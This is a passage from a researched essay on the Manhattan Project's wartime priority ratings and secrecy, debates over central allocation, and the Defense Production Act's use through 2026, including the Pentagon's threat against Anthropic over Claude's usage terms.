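Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, chaired a special Senate committee that looked for waste and corruption in the defence programme. In June 1943 it began asking about the purchase of land near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford works. Groves had Stimson intervene, according to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*.

Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June. In the transcript reproduced in *Truman* (2005), he described the plant as part of a very important secret development and himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it. This was a large exaggeration, since many scientists and officers knew. Truman said he did not need to hear any more and agreed to leave the site out of his investigation, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for it.

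Truman gave way because Stimson, the Secretary of War, had personally vouched for the plant in the middle of a war. Stimson had no authority to give a senator orders, but the War Department could refuse access, and Patterson recalled that it had done so when the committee decided to visit Pasco.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was harder to put off. He regularly inspected military sites for waste, apparently at his own expense, and sat on the subcommittee that handled the Army's money. Early in 1944 he demanded to visit the project, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later he was angry that the department still would not give him any details.

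On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two other Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project. He asked them to trust it because Bush and other eminent people supported it, the country's most capable companies were building it, and Groves spent all his time on it. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what public money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

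Engel had some power because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's spending report within days, and one speech could have drawn attention to the project. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly to Patterson, urged him to show Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, housing, roads and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this to Stimson and suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two congressmen to tour the main sites. According to Statecraft, Roosevelt approved a visit to Oak Ridge by Engel and a few colleagues but died before it took place, and they went with Truman's permission.

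Official power to stop questions depended on who was asking. Within the executive branch, the District could get rules waived and have an officer's certificate accepted as proof. The War Department could withhold facts from Congress and refuse visits, but it needed congressional leaders to keep an item out of debate, and even then it had to make concessions to one persistent member. The press was under wartime censorship, but personal pressure mattered there too. Rayburn later told a historian that he had once caught a briefed congressman talking to a reporter. He said he had told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

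A private company could have kept its designs secret and declined to talk to reporters, but it could not have moved rail cars through an embargo on its own certificate or persuaded Truman to drop an inquiry by offering to take responsibility.

### What outsiders could work out

None of this hid the existence of a huge project. In February 1945 Patterson put its workforce at 120,000 and thought members of Congress were bound to discuss the project privately. Constituents had told them about the sites, and the District's trouble finding workers had spread the news further. There were rumours of waste and expensive housing. Secrecy itself attracted attention, as when Engel realised something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge because the Army would not let him in.

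The project's purchases contained more specific clues. The District made special efforts to relieve shortages of vacuum tubes, valves, Pyrex glass and Geiger tubes, which detect radiation. A physicist who learned that a secret construction programme was short of Geiger tubes might have guessed much about its purpose. Most suppliers knew only about their own orders, but a few, such as Leeds and Northrup, knew more. The District put the Leeds and Northrup official who coordinated its orders through a security clearance.

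An outsider could therefore have learned where the main sites were, roughly how large they were and that they had an exceptional claim on scarce goods, without learning what they made. Truman, whose committee had asked about Hanford in 1943, did not know about the bomb project until he became President in April 1945. The authority used to stop his questions did not prevent insiders from passing on secrets. When Truman told Stalin in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the bomb from Soviet spies.

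## What other war programmes lost, and whether the powers were necessary

Roosevelt made Donald Nelson fully responsible for the country's rubber supply two days before Nelson signed Groves's letter in September 1942. Japan had cut off more than 90 per cent of rubber imports. According to *Full Tide of War*, military and other essential users would need 842,000 tons between July 1942 and January 1944, not counting any for private car tyres, and the country could count on only 631,000. New synthetic rubber plants had to supply the rest. If they opened on schedule, the country would have about 100,000 tons to spare, but a four-month delay would leave too little for both a mechanised army and essential civilian traffic.

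Nelson therefore had good reason to tell Groves that other vital projects already desperately needed better ratings. The Rubber Survey Committee had told Roosevelt on 10 September that the synthetic rubber programme needed assured priority arrangements to succeed on time. James Conant, one of the committee's three members, also supervised the atomic research, so that month he was supporting two programmes that needed the same kinds of valves, pumps and heat exchangers.

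### Conflicts without measured delays

Aviation fuel was under similar pressure. Time reported that 450 plants were working day and night to make 930 per cent more 100-octane petrol than in 1941. The Petroleum Administration for War then told them that some of the more active theatres might need up to 50 per cent more fuel than it had estimated for the next two or three months.

Officials put a programme on the National Production Urgency List only if it had fallen far enough behind to threaten military operations, or if its product would shorten the war. The May 1945 issue, which the Manhattan District reprinted in its history, included 100-octane petrol, mortar ammunition and general-purpose bombs, all of which ranked below the District. When a District order displaced an order for one of these programmes, it probably delayed a programme that was already late.

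The District's history records that the District competed with the petrol, ammunition and tyre programmes for Duriron's valves and with the Navy for Brewster's machine tools, but not how long these rivals waited. It does not mention any landing craft that sailed late because of the bomb. The only delay whose length can be worked out from it is a paper company's month-long wait for an industrial truck.

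This gap matters because Patterson assured Nelson, in a letter of 31 January 1944, that the project's needs for equipment, materials and labour had not proved so large, or of such a kind, "as to interfere seriously with other important programs". In the same letter he warned that publicity for rival programmes would seriously affect the District's progress unless Nelson put the District ahead of them. He enclosed his letter of July 1943 asking for first call on workers, and added that Admiral King, the head of the Navy, had fully agreed with it.

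The District's own history, finished three and a half years later, is less reassuring. The District's contractors and scientists knew they were working on the country's top job and expected somebody to get them whatever they asked for. They were also doing research, construction and production at the same time. The result was "countless last minute procurements", nearly all of which needed AAA ratings, directives or some other special action. These late orders tended to disrupt production in various plants and delay other important programmes. The WPB and the production staff of the Army Service Forces complained about this constantly.

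Patterson was asking for a favour in his letter, so he had reason to play down the harm. His claim may also have been closer to the truth in January 1944 than by the summer. Construction employment peaked in April, and the worst congestion at Duriron, Thordarson and Allis-Chalmers came in the spring and summer. In May the Army set up its 24-hour emergency procedure because some of the District's requests interfered too much with other programmes for the WPB's industry divisions to settle them.

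The District's admission carries more weight because it went against the purpose of the history. But the history does not record which programmes lost time, or how much. The District tried to limit the damage by telling its officers to order earlier, standardising its requirements so that factories had fewer different items to make, and looking for new suppliers. In some cases it obtained machinery and workers to enlarge a supplier's plant, which sometimes benefited other agencies. This was one of the few things the District did that added capacity instead of changing whose orders were filled first.

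Even a full record of late deliveries would not show how much of the harm the District caused, because the rival programmes also delayed one another and themselves. *Full Tide of War* describes shipyards holding steel that they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels. It also describes supply officers pressing to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Using steel, textiles and valves for these goods was delaying articles that the Army turned out to need for the landings in North Africa. A delay to a landing craft in 1944 might equally have been caused by the District's demand for valves or by a Navy order placed too early.

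### How much of the war economy the project took

The project was a small part of the American war effort. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its cost through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with about $3.3 trillion for the whole war effort. The Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the B-29 bomber at about $3 billion in wartime dollars, 50 percent more than the atomic bomb.

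The project's spending was concentrated in a short period, so its share was larger at its height. By mid-1944 it was spending $100 million a month, according to Atomic Archive. In the series that Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce, national security spending that year was $92 billion at 1943 prices. The munitions industries employed 9.6 million people that June.

| Measure | Project | Comparison | Share |
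|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 1996 dollars | $20 billion | $3.3 trillion for the war | 0.6% |
| Annual rate of spending, mid-1944 | $1.2 billion | $92 billion of national security spending | 1.3% |
| People employed, June 1944 | 125,310 | 9.6 million munitions workers | 1.3% |
| Electricity, August 1945 (Oak Ridge only) | 200 million kWh | 22,700 million kWh generated nationally | 0.9% |

The employment figures are only a guide to scale, because two thirds of the project's workers were building plants, while the munitions figure covers people working in plants.

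Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from national statistics that Oak Ridge at full operation used about 0.9 per cent of the electric power generated in the United States. This is far below the famous figure of one seventh, which Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Marshall as District Engineer, gave in his memoirs. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power system that supplied the site. The lines into Oak Ridge could carry up to 310 megawatts, about an eighth of the Authority's capacity in August 1945.

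Nichols's mistake illustrates how the project's share of a resource could be small nationally but large in a particular region or plant. The project took about 1 per cent of the nation's electricity but about 10 per cent of the Tennessee Valley's. An estimate reported by the Veterans Breakfast Club has it using more than half of all the Army's construction labour and steel in 1943. At Duriron it took about 95 per cent of the alloy-steel machining. Patterson could therefore truthfully say that the project's requirements were small in the national totals, even though it had taken nearly all the capacity needed by a refinery builder waiting for Duriron's valves.

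### Why 4 per cent understates the AAA rating

The District issued AAA certificates for about $77 million of goods, roughly 4 per cent of the project's cost of about $2 billion. AAA covered a larger share of the goods the project bought, because much of the $2 billion went on wages, land, fees and the running of the plants, none of which could carry a rating. The 4 per cent figure alone therefore doesn't show that the project could have managed without the rating.

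A more important reason is that a plant can stand idle because one part is missing. Suppose a $10 million building is complete except for a set of valves worth $20,000. An AAA certificate for the valves would add almost nothing to the District's total, but it would determine when the building started operating. At the spending rate of mid-1944, a month's delay to the whole project would have cost up to $100 million, more than the combined value of all the AAA certificates the District issued. For the project, the certificates would have been worthwhile if together they had brought the bomb forward by a few weeks.

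The total also omits the thousands of directives and the orders on which the District never had to use AAA. A manufacturer who knew the District could issue the rating had a reason to offer an early delivery date before it did.

On the other hand, an early delivery helped only if the plant was not waiting for something else. According to Atomic Archive, in the summer of 1944 K-25 still lacked a suitable barrier, the porous material through which the uranium gas had to pass, and without one the plant might have been useless. Hanford did not have enough of the uranium slugs that fuelled its reactors, and Y-12 was having trouble with its operations. These were largely engineering problems that higher priority would not have solved. Three months earlier, the District had put AAA ratings on $2.5 million of blowers for K-25. If the barrier was going to hold up the plant anyway, some of those ratings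 delayed other customers without saving the project any time.

The District's history claims that without its priority "the project could not have succeeded", but a slower project might still have produced a bomb. A better test is how many months the ratings saved on the parts that determined the finishing date, which the history does not show.

### The case for central allocation

Historians have argued for decades about whether government control made American war production possible, mostly about the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP), which rationed steel, copper and aluminium. Eliot Janeway's *The Struggle for Survival* (1951) did the most to establish the case in favour. Janeway wrote that American output of finished munitions rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943, at practically the same prices. He credited the plan, which he said had "flooded the fighting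 fronts with firepower". R. Elberton Smith, in the Army's official history *The Army and Economic Mobilization* (1959), compared the launch of the plan to D-Day.

The theory behind the praise was sensible. If the government fixes prices and leaves buyers to compete for steel, they hoard it, bribe suppliers and spend their time searching for it. Rationing reduces all three. Rationing was also meant to force the services to shrink programmes that added up to far more than the economy could make. In October 1942 the WPB's planners put the programmes for 1943 at $115 billion and judged them impossible.

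Many later historians followed Janeway, including Rockoff in a 1984 book that he and Landon-Lane now count "as part of the mistaken majority".

### Landon-Lane and Rockoff's test

Janeway had compared two annual totals. If output climbs steeply throughout one year and then levels off, the next year's total will be much higher even though growth has stopped. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore used monthly figures. The WPB's index of the physical volume of munitions added up aircraft, ships, guns, ammunition and other goods at fixed prices, usually those of August 1943. When the CMP became compulsory in July 1943, the index already stood at 86 per cent of its wartime peak. A separate quarterly estimate of war output, by the economist Simon Kuznets, rose only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year.

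They then looked for trend breaks, the months in which the growth of each series changed most clearly. If the plan had transformed production, growth should have accelerated around the middle of 1943. Instead it accelerated in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor, in every series except combat and motor vehicles. The total index had been rising by about 0.65 points a month. From January 1942 it rose by about 4.35 points a month until December 1943, when it began to fall. Between those dates only ammunition accelerated again, in February 1943, two months before the plan partly took effect.

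The allotments also suggested that metal was no longer very scarce. An allotment matters only when demand exceeds supply, and the government agencies did not use all of theirs. In the third quarter of 1943 they issued copper allotments to their contractors for only 95 per cent of the expected supply, and in the fourth quarter they issued aluminium allotments for under 88 per cent. Copper production had already peaked in June 1943, and aluminium production peaked in October, because orders fell, not because the mills had reached capacity. Some agencies may have held allotments in reserve, which would be consistent with a shortage, but the other likely explanations, such as exaggerated requests, would not be consistent with one.

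Landon-Lane and Rockoff consider two objections. The first is that firms might have adjusted to the plan early, since the government announced it in November 1942. They doubt this, because the WPB had little credibility by then and news of coming rationing would have encouraged firms to hoard. The second is that the plan might have prevented a collapse in late 1943. They reply that factories with trained workers and settled suppliers can normally keep output high as long as orders continue.

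They also tested whether munitions output grew faster once the plan was in force, after allowing for the number of unemployed workers still available. They estimated that it grew 1.16 percentage points a month faster, but with so few months of data, the standard error works out at about 2.8 points. The true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly minus 4 to plus 7 points a month, so the test cannot rule out even an enormous benefit from the plan. The timing evidence is stronger, because most of the growth had happened before the plan existed.

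Their alternative explanation is a gold rush: firms hurried into munitions once they saw what the government would pay, and output lagged mostly because factories took time to build. Real corporate profits after tax rose by almost half between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, which critics had blamed for expanding too slowly, built new aluminium plants once federal contracts offered it good profits at little risk. Workers moved for money too. Janeway himself described how a DuPont powder project in Charleston, Indiana, drew so many job-seekers that the town grew from 800 people to more than 15,000.

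But firms were rushing for government contracts. Although the January 1942 break came 18 months before the Controlled Materials Plan (CMP) became compulsory, officials had started giving military orders priority ratings well before then. The test therefore compares two systems of control and does not show what firms would have done if the government had only paid them.

The economist Alexander Field also casts doubt on the success story, finding that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made. Landon-Lane and Rockoff's figures show output per worker in munitions rising several times over in the same period, but they cover only the war industries, which had started from almost nothing. If Field is right about manufacturing as a whole, America won the production war by putting in vast amounts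 of labour and machinery, without using them especially well, whether under planning or the profit motive.

### What the test leaves open about single orders

Landon-Lane and Rockoff measured how much the country produced, whereas an AAA rating changed who received the output first. In the invented example of the pump plant, the new customer got his pumps five months sooner, but a monthly production index would have shown no effect. The bomb project could likewise have gained a year from its ratings without visibly changing the munitions index.

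The CMP was also a poor proxy for the District's powers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that the plan in principle excluded attempts to hurry controlled metals to individual projects, which was the purpose of an AAA certificate. A government that divided steel badly among fourteen agencies could still be good at getting one transformer to Oak Ridge.

The District reported that it could always obtain the metal allotments it needed, despite its poor forecasts. But by the second half of 1943, other agencies were leaving allotments unused, so the District's easy supply of steel, copper and aluminium may have owed as much to general abundance as to its standing. This does not apply to valves, motors and bearings, which remained scarce after the metals had become plentiful.

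### Money without priority

Without a special claim on factories, the bomb project would seemingly have failed even with the same budget, because General Electric would have filled AA-1 orders first. But the government itself had created that obstacle in three ways.

The government had filled the factories with its own orders and attached ratings that manufacturers were legally bound to obey. It had also frozen prices. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes the General Maximum Price Regulation, under which, from 11 May 1942, a manufacturer covered by the rules could not charge more than his highest price of that March, so a buyer in a hurry could not offer him a premium. The government had banned some kinds of work outright, and an order of April 1942 restricted construction that it considered non-essential. A private company with $2 billion and a design for a uranium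 plant would have needed official permission to start building.

On this argument, the AAA rating mostly let the project past barriers that the state had created. With free prices and no ratings, Groves could have paid General Electric to put his equipment first, and General Electric could have compensated the customers who waited. The project might have been able to afford this. If every item on the District's AAA certificates had cost twice as much, it would have paid another $77 million, or about 4 per cent of its budget. At five times the price, it would have paid about $308 million more, or 15 per cent.

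Higher prices can also increase supply, which ratings cannot do. The government therefore paid copper companies a premium of 17 cents a pound for output above a quota. In 1943 about 21 per cent of the copper supply came from this extra output, at a cost of about $25 million. A free market might also have put the idle steel in the shipyards to use, because a yard that could not use its steel for 18 months would have had a reason to sell it to a yard building escort vessels.

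The argument is weak because the other bidders, including the Navy, the Army Air Forces and the synthetic rubber programme, also had virtually unlimited appropriations. If Groves had offered twice the normal price for a pump, an admiral could have offered three times, and both offers would have been backed by the Treasury. Bidding would have settled the matter only if somebody had limited each agency's budget according to the importance of its work, which would have required the same decision about priorities that Nelson had to make. Bidding would also have risked a general rise in prices like that of 1914 to 1920, when wholesale prices rose 125 per cent. And a contractor paying five times the going rate for valves would have drawn attention to the project that the District was trying to hide.

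In a peacetime economy, a private buyer would have bid against firms that had to make a profit, and few of them could have matched an offer of five times the price. In 1942 he would have been subject to the government's rules while bidding against its money.

### Shortages that money could not quickly cure

Some shortages could not be solved by changing how supplies were distributed. When Japan took the rubber plantations, neither a priority rating nor a high price could have replaced the lost rubber. The remedy was to build synthetic rubber plants, which took time and needed components that other programmes wanted. Field argues that the shortage hurt productivity across manufacturing and seriously endangered the country's military strength, and that larger stockpiles or an earlier synthetic industry could have reduced the risk. Spending money would have worked well in 1939, but by 1942 it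 was no longer enough on its own.

Skilled machinists and machine tools were an intermediate case between rubber and General Electric's order book, because nobody could greatly increase their number within a few months. When Allis-Chalmers needed 300 more machinists for its blowers, a directive moved them from other work, and the customers for that work had to wait. They would also have had to wait if higher wages had drawn the machinists away. A physical shortage therefore makes some loss unavoidable, but it does not show that only the state could decide who bore it.

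The two methods differ in speed and in who bears the loss. The directive of 4 August 1944 moved the machinists as soon as the company obeyed it. A wage offer would have needed the approval of the wage authorities, and some men would have refused it. But a customer who sold his place in the queue would have received something for it, whereas one displaced by a rating or a directive usually received nothing. The District's powers cost the project little partly because the resulting delays to other programmes did not appear in its accounts.

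Priority could not make up for an economy that was too small. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010*, Japan's bomb research could not keep a high priority as scarcities grew. A government with fewer factories and engineers gives up more when it assigns any of them to a project with a distant payoff. The United States could put a speculative weapon ahead of landing craft because it was also building landing craft in great numbers, and the project took only about one per cent of its war spending.

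### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The best evidence on whether government rules or physical capacity was the main obstacle would be the delivery dates that individual factories promised before and after an order received an AAA rating. If the rules were the main obstacle, the rating should have brought delivery forward sharply, without new workers or machines, wherever the maker had other customers' orders to postpone. If capacity was the main obstacle, the rating should have done little until somebody supplied more workers or machines. General Electric fits the first pattern and Allis-Chalmers the second. The District asked every supplier for a delivery date before it sought a higher rating, so its files must once have held hundreds of such comparisons, but its history does not give both dates for any order.

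Evidence about purchases outside the rating system would also help show whether the powers were necessary. The District obtained about 4,000 used machine tools while manufacturers were quoting delivery times of four to six months for some new ones. If its buyers got the used tools quickly by paying more, they could have managed without ratings in many cases. If they got them mainly because the Army, the Navy and federal lending agencies agreed to transfer them, as at Brewster, then official standing mattered even where no rating applied. The District's total combines purchases, leases and transfers from other agencies, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

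The end of the war does not show which explanation is right, because the controls and the competition for equipment eased together. The WPB closed in November 1945, and its successor steadily relaxed the controls. By February 1946 the District was still operating its plants but no longer needed its priorities section, which it had abolished. However, the cancellation of war contracts had also removed competing orders and released machinists and machine tools, and the District had largely finished its own building programme. Both explanations predict that it would stop needing special ratings in those circumstances. A cleaner test would need a large, urgent project that had to buy scarce equipment in a crowded market where the government had neither fixed the prices nor reserved the factories for itself.

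## Priority powers after the war, 1945–2026

After the War Production Board closed in November 1945, Congress let most wartime controls on industry expire. It restored them in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, by passing the Defense Production Act (DPA). The Council on Foreign Relations says the law was modelled on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Bell writes in an Army history of the Act that it allowed President Truman to prioritize orders, allocate materials, requisition equipment, expand plants, and control wages and prices.

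The Commerce Department's new National Production Authority began with one rating for defence orders, DO, and later added a higher one, DX, for the most urgent programmes. In July 1951 the agency revived the Controlled Materials Plan. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not use the seizure procedures that Congress had provided, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize the mills.

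In 1953 Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven original titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control credit expired. The surviving titles were Title I, which covers priorities and allocations; Title III, which pays for new supply; and Title VII, which contains general provisions.

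The end of price control made a large difference to private buyers. In most years since 1953, a company without a rating could have offered General Electric a premium to be served before everyone except customers with rated orders.

### DO and DX ratings today

Since 1984 the Commerce Department has run most of the priority system through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A manufacturer must put DX orders ahead of DO orders, and DO orders ahead of unrated ones. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the manufacturer gives precedence to the one due first or, if both are due on the same day, the one it received first.

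The Defense Department and a few other agencies can put DO ratings on contracts for approved programmes. Only the Secretary of Defense or his deputy can give a programme a DX rating. A company cannot rate its own orders, but it can pass on a rating that came with a government contract or ask an agency to take up its case with the Commerce Department. Other departments run similar systems for food, health supplies, energy and transport.

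A shipyard's rated order for valves would go through these steps:

1. The shipyard sends the valve maker an order with the rating and a specific delivery date.
2. The valve maker has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order, and 10 for a DX order.
3. If it cannot meet the date, it must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can meet.
4. Once it accepts, it moves other work only as far as necessary to deliver on time.
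5. It puts the same rating on its own orders for castings and steel.

A purchasing officer in February 1942 would have recognised most of this. The Commerce Department can still issue a directive to a named firm, and that directive overrides even a DX rating. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum penalties for cheating under the Controlled Materials Plan in 1943 were the same, but the fine is now trivial for a large company.

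Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a firm may refuse a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious hardship.

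A firm that delivers late to one customer because it obeyed a rated order from another is not liable for damages. Without this protection, a manufacturer would have to choose between breaking the law and breaking a contract, and would have good reason to fight every rating.

The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, a briefing from the Marine Corps University. Unlike during the priority inflation of 1942, most of the economy's orders are now commercial and unrated, so a DO order can usually move ahead of other orders. This is probably why two grades have been enough for seventy years, when a dozen were not enough for the wartime agencies.

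### Apollo, airliners and a drug for eye disease

President Eisenhower gave the long-range missile programmes the highest national priority in the 1950s, and they carried DX ratings. NASA asked for the same rating for Mercury, its first programme to put a man in space, and got it in 1959. In April 1962 President Kennedy approved a DX rating for the Apollo Moon landing programme, including its spacecraft, launch vehicles and facilities.

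Apollo's priority rating was more generous than anything Groves received, because it covered the whole programme, including buildings, and not just single items. But the missile programmes had the same rating, so Apollo's orders could not take precedence over theirs.

The best record of a displaced customer's losses comes from the Vietnam War. Eastern Air Lines had ordered about a hundred jets from Douglas Aircraft, which became part of McDonnell Douglas. Ninety arrived an average of roughly 80 days late, while military work took engines, parts and labour. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the award and ordered a new trial, in *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*. The court held that the Defense Production Act could excuse the delays even where officials had pressed for priority informally, without issuing a formal rating.

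These delays had a measured length and a price, unlike most of the delays the Manhattan District caused. The informal pressure probably worked because everybody knew a formal order could follow.

Covid-19 vaccines produced a case even closer to the wartime ones, because two customers needed the same production line. Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, then the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and threaten sight. The contract manufacturer Catalent filled the vials. In December 2020 Horizon announced that vaccine orders under the Act had taken the company's slots at Catalent and that patients would face a shortage. Tepezza sales fell from more than $300 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021. Supplies resumed that spring, after regulators approved larger batches.

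Horizon lost its place in the queue even though it had money and a very expensive product. The vaccines may well have been worth the delay, but the patients who waited had not agreed to it, and the Act did not require anyone to compensate them.

### Paying for capacity under section 303

Section 303, part of Title III, increases supply by allowing the government to buy goods, promise to buy them in future, or subsidise a firm to build a plant it would not otherwise have built. The wartime copper premium worked in a similar way.

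Suppose the invented plant that makes 10 pumps a month gets a section 303 grant for new machinery, which takes three months to install and raises output to 15 pumps a month. The new customer with an AA-3 order gets his five pumps after about four and two-thirds months instead of five and a half. The last customer in the queue gets his full order more than a month sooner, and nobody waits longer. But with an AAA rating, the new customer would have had his pumps in half a month. Title I is therefore better for a buyer in a hurry, while Title III is more useful to a government that expects the shortage to last.

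The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes Section 303's own limits. The President must personally determine that certain conditions exist before the government can spend the money. Spending above $50 million on any one industrial shortfall normally requires an act of Congress. The fund behind Title III can carry over no more than $750 million of uncommitted money from year to year.

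Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Defense Production Act since the 2020 financial year, $10 billion of it in one pandemic law. For 2027 the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

### Whether the Act is in force

The Act has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, sometimes late. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole of the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush instead used a power in the 1948 draft law that lets the President place priority orders for the armed forces and has no expiry date. Most of the Act lapsed again on 30 September 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a law firm's note to clients, said the loss of the rating system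 probably had the widest effect on contractors. Congress revived the Act that November.

Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026 and, in a spending law, to 11 December. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) replaces the first date with the second. The President signed the spending law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act was therefore still in force in the first week of December, but due to expire within days.

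Four sections have no expiry date and so do not depend on these renewals, including the protection from liability and the power to arrange voluntary agreements between companies (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If the rest lapsed, a manufacturer would still be protected for having obeyed an earlier order, but the government would have to rely on narrower laws to issue new orders.

### What the government did with the Act in 2026

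President Trump's administration invoked the Act repeatedly in 2026. News reports often described these actions in the same terms, although the administration gave a direct order to a company in only one case.

| Date | Action | Does it rank orders or fund supply? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Order to Sable Offshore to restart a pipeline | Neither in the usual sense: it commands one firm under Title I |
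| April | Determinations on natural gas, the electricity grid and other energy supply | Funds supply |
| 11 June | Finding on munitions | Neither: it calls for voluntary agreements |
| September | Change in who may use the energy powers | Neither: it widens the group of officials who can act |
| 22 October | Memorandum on oil | Funds supply |

The April determinations declared various kinds of energy capacity essential to national defence, which section 303 requires before the government can pay to expand that capacity. They did not give a utility's order for a transformer priority over other orders, although such equipment was in short supply. By October some of the money had gone to a pipeline to carry gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the award as the latest in a series.

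The October memorandum did for oil much what the April determinations had done for gas. It authorised purchases and financial support for exploration, production and refining but named no projects, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration promised lower fuel prices, but experts consulted for CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were sceptical. The pump example suggests one reason, which is that money for new capacity cannot lower prices until the capacity is built.

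The munitions finding came after the war in Iran had drained American stocks. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) reported that Trump cited "systemic constraints in the munitions industrial base" and told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to seek voluntary agreements with industry. Such agreements let competing firms plan production together with some protection from antitrust law. The Pentagon could already give priority ratings to its munitions contracts, so the finding suggests that the problem was plant capacity rather than competing orders. The finding rests on one of the Defense Production Act's permanent sections.

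The September order let the Interior and Energy departments use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). It revised a 2012 order that the President had amended in March, just before the Energy Department used its new authority on Sable.

Sable, a Texas company, owned offshore oil platforms and a pipeline in California that state regulators had kept closed after a 2015 spill. On 13 March 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the company to restart them. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) blamed California's policies for leaving the region and its military bases dependent on foreign oil. Ten days earlier, the Department of Justice's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) had concluded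 that an order under the Act could override state law and shield a company from penalties for breaching a court-approved settlement.

California sued, and in the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) its Attorney General described Sable as short of capital and desperate for revenue, and said the company had itself requested the order. The industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy reported that a federal judge, Stephen Wilson, later let Sable rely on the order to continue moving oil.

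The order resembles a WPB directive in form, but Sable, a private operator, wanted to receive it and used it as a permit to get around a state's restrictions.

### The threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Anthropic had a defence contract, on terms the Pentagon had accepted, that barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

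On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Officials warned that the government might otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Act to use its software anyway, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the government's power depended on what the Pentagon wanted. Its power to demand priority access to the service Anthropic already sold was well established. But the dispute was over terms of use, and for that the government would need the less familiar parts of Title I, which let the President compel a firm to accept a contract and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Officials have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

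If the government demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the product was the same and only the terms differed. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it offered nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government was demanding something it did not supply. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation language arguably favoured the government. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk".

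A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in restraints would have been harder to defend. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has noted that some agencies believe they can force a company to accept orders for products it does not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to clearly authorize this, and it did not. The government could point to the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. But courts have grown suspicious of claims that vague statutes grant vast powers, and forced retraining might also raise free speech questions.

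The wartime record supports the distinction between existing and new products. Whatever the law allows, retraining a frontier model against its developer's wishes looks more like DuPont's work on Hanford, which Groves secured by agreement, than like a supplier's routine output.

No court ruled on any of this, because the Pentagon did not issue an order. By that Friday, according to Lawfare, the legal publication that ran Rozenshtein's article, the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with six months to phase out its services. Anthropic promised to challenge the designation. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated it as indispensable.

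Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected that such a use would destroy bipartisan support for a strong Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The government had applied the Act to AI before, but only to collect information. Under President Biden, it required developers to report on their training runs and safety tests. Neither case involved getting an AI company's own orders filled first, which proposals for a DX rating for AI would do.

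### How broad the powers should be

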